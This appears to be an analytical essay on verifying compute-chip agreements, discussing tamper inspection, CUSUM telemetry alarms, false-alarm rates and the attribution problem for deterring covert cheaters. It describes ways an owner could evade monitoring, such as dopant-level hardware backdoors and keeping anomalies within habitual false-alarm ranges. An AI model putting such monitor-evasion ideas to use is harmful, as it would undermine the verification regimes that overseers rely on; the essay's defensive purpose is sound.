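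Physical inspection is the first step that can show directly that someone has tampered with the board. It works best when the verifier can compare the chip with a trusted sample or take it to a laboratory, though even a laboratory may miss some changes. Cankaya cites research in which altering the dopants (the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties) created a hidden backdoor without adding or moving any circuits, and describes such changes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. This matters less if the chip was genuine on delivery, since an owner would find it very hard to alter the dopants in a finished chip.

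After an investigation, the verifier resets the sum to zero and decides whether to keep the old baseline. If the recheck found nothing, keeping it is safer, because tampering may have only paused and could resume while the verifier collects readings for a new baseline. A clean chip with an accurate baseline has less than a 0.04% chance of raising another false alarm within three years, so a second alarm deserves a full investigation. If inspectors found an innocent but permanent change, such as a replaced regulator, the verifier needs a new baseline, because the old one would cause the same alarm again.

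### The attribution problem

Some investigations won't find a clear cause, which matters for deterrence. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This adversary wants to cheat without being caught, and is deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A single failure exposes a covert adversary, whereas an openly hostile attacker can simply try again. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prevent every violation, and random checks can be enough.

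That reasoning works only if detecting a mismatch proves cheating. In practice, Cankaya notes, a verifier can't tell from a mismatch whether cheating, a random bit flip or a mistake in the evaluation software caused it. Deterrence weakens if owners know that the verifier will excuse anomalies as malfunctions, but if the verifier treats every technical bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse under false accusations. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

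Deterring tampering can require a much larger penalty if the verifier often can't prove what caused an alarm. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of tampering. If every detection led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 times the owner's gain from tampering. If the verifier could prove the cause in only one in five detected cases, the probability of punishment would fall to 18%, and the penalty would have to be about 5.6 times the gain.

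Cankaya recommends testing the system to find its typical false alarms and their sources, and having the parties agree in advance on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure and investigation that reliably attributes the anomaly to either technical error or malice. The working paper doesn't design this procedure. Cankaya treats the meaning of "investigation" as partly political and asks readers what they can borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

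Having the owner commit to data by hash reduces the number of ambiguous cases. An owner who can't produce data that match an earlier hash has failed the check outright. If a recomputation gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause might be a false declaration or a technical problem. A chip agreement could similarly treat withholding a signed record as a failure, since the owner can be required to keep it, but call for an investigation when telemetry crosses a CUSUM threshold, since a worn fan could cause that.

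One objection is that a cheater can succeed without evading the monitor, by staying within the range of anomalies that the verifier is used to seeing and learns to ignore after repeated false alarms. On this view, better politics can't solve the attribution problem, because the detector's false alarm rate limits what any investigation could attribute.

The last part of the objection is too strong. The false alarm rate limits what the verifier can conclude from an alarm alone, but an inspection that finds a foreign device adds evidence that was not in the telemetry. Habituation is a real risk, but the verifier can reduce it by monitoring how often alarms occur. In the earlier example, an owner who shifted 1,000 chips by 0.25 raised the number of alarms from the CUSUM designed for δ = 1 from one a month to about four. Each alarm on its own could be mistaken for a false one, but a Poisson CUSUM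 on the monthly count, set to raise a false alarm once a century, would detect the increase in roughly three months.

Innocent changes also weaken this defence. If the fleet already produced 4.4 innocent alarms a month, detecting three additional ones would take about ten months, and the verifier would have to know the normal rate accurately. An owner who tampered with only a few chips would hardly change the number of alarms.

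Cankaya's requirement that every investigation end in a finding of error or malice may also be too demanding. The discrepancy at the Tokai fuel plant remained unresolved for years, even though the material had stayed inside the building. An agreement could allow a third result, "unexplained", and require the owner to replace the chip without admitting fault. In the example, replacing every chip that raised an alarm would mean replacing about 70 of the 100,000 chips a year. The only penalty for tampering would be the loss of the chip, so repeated unexplained cases at the same facility would still need a stronger response, such as more frequent inspections.

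The owner also needs protection, since a verifier could use alarms as a pretext to examine confidential hardware. Cankaya addresses a related problem, in which devices could leak one bit each time they deliberately cause a fault, and proposes that the parties agree on a budget for such faults and suspect whoever exceeds it. For chip telemetry, the parties could agree in advance on the baseline method, the threshold and the number of inspections, and each could recalculate every alarm from the same signed readings.
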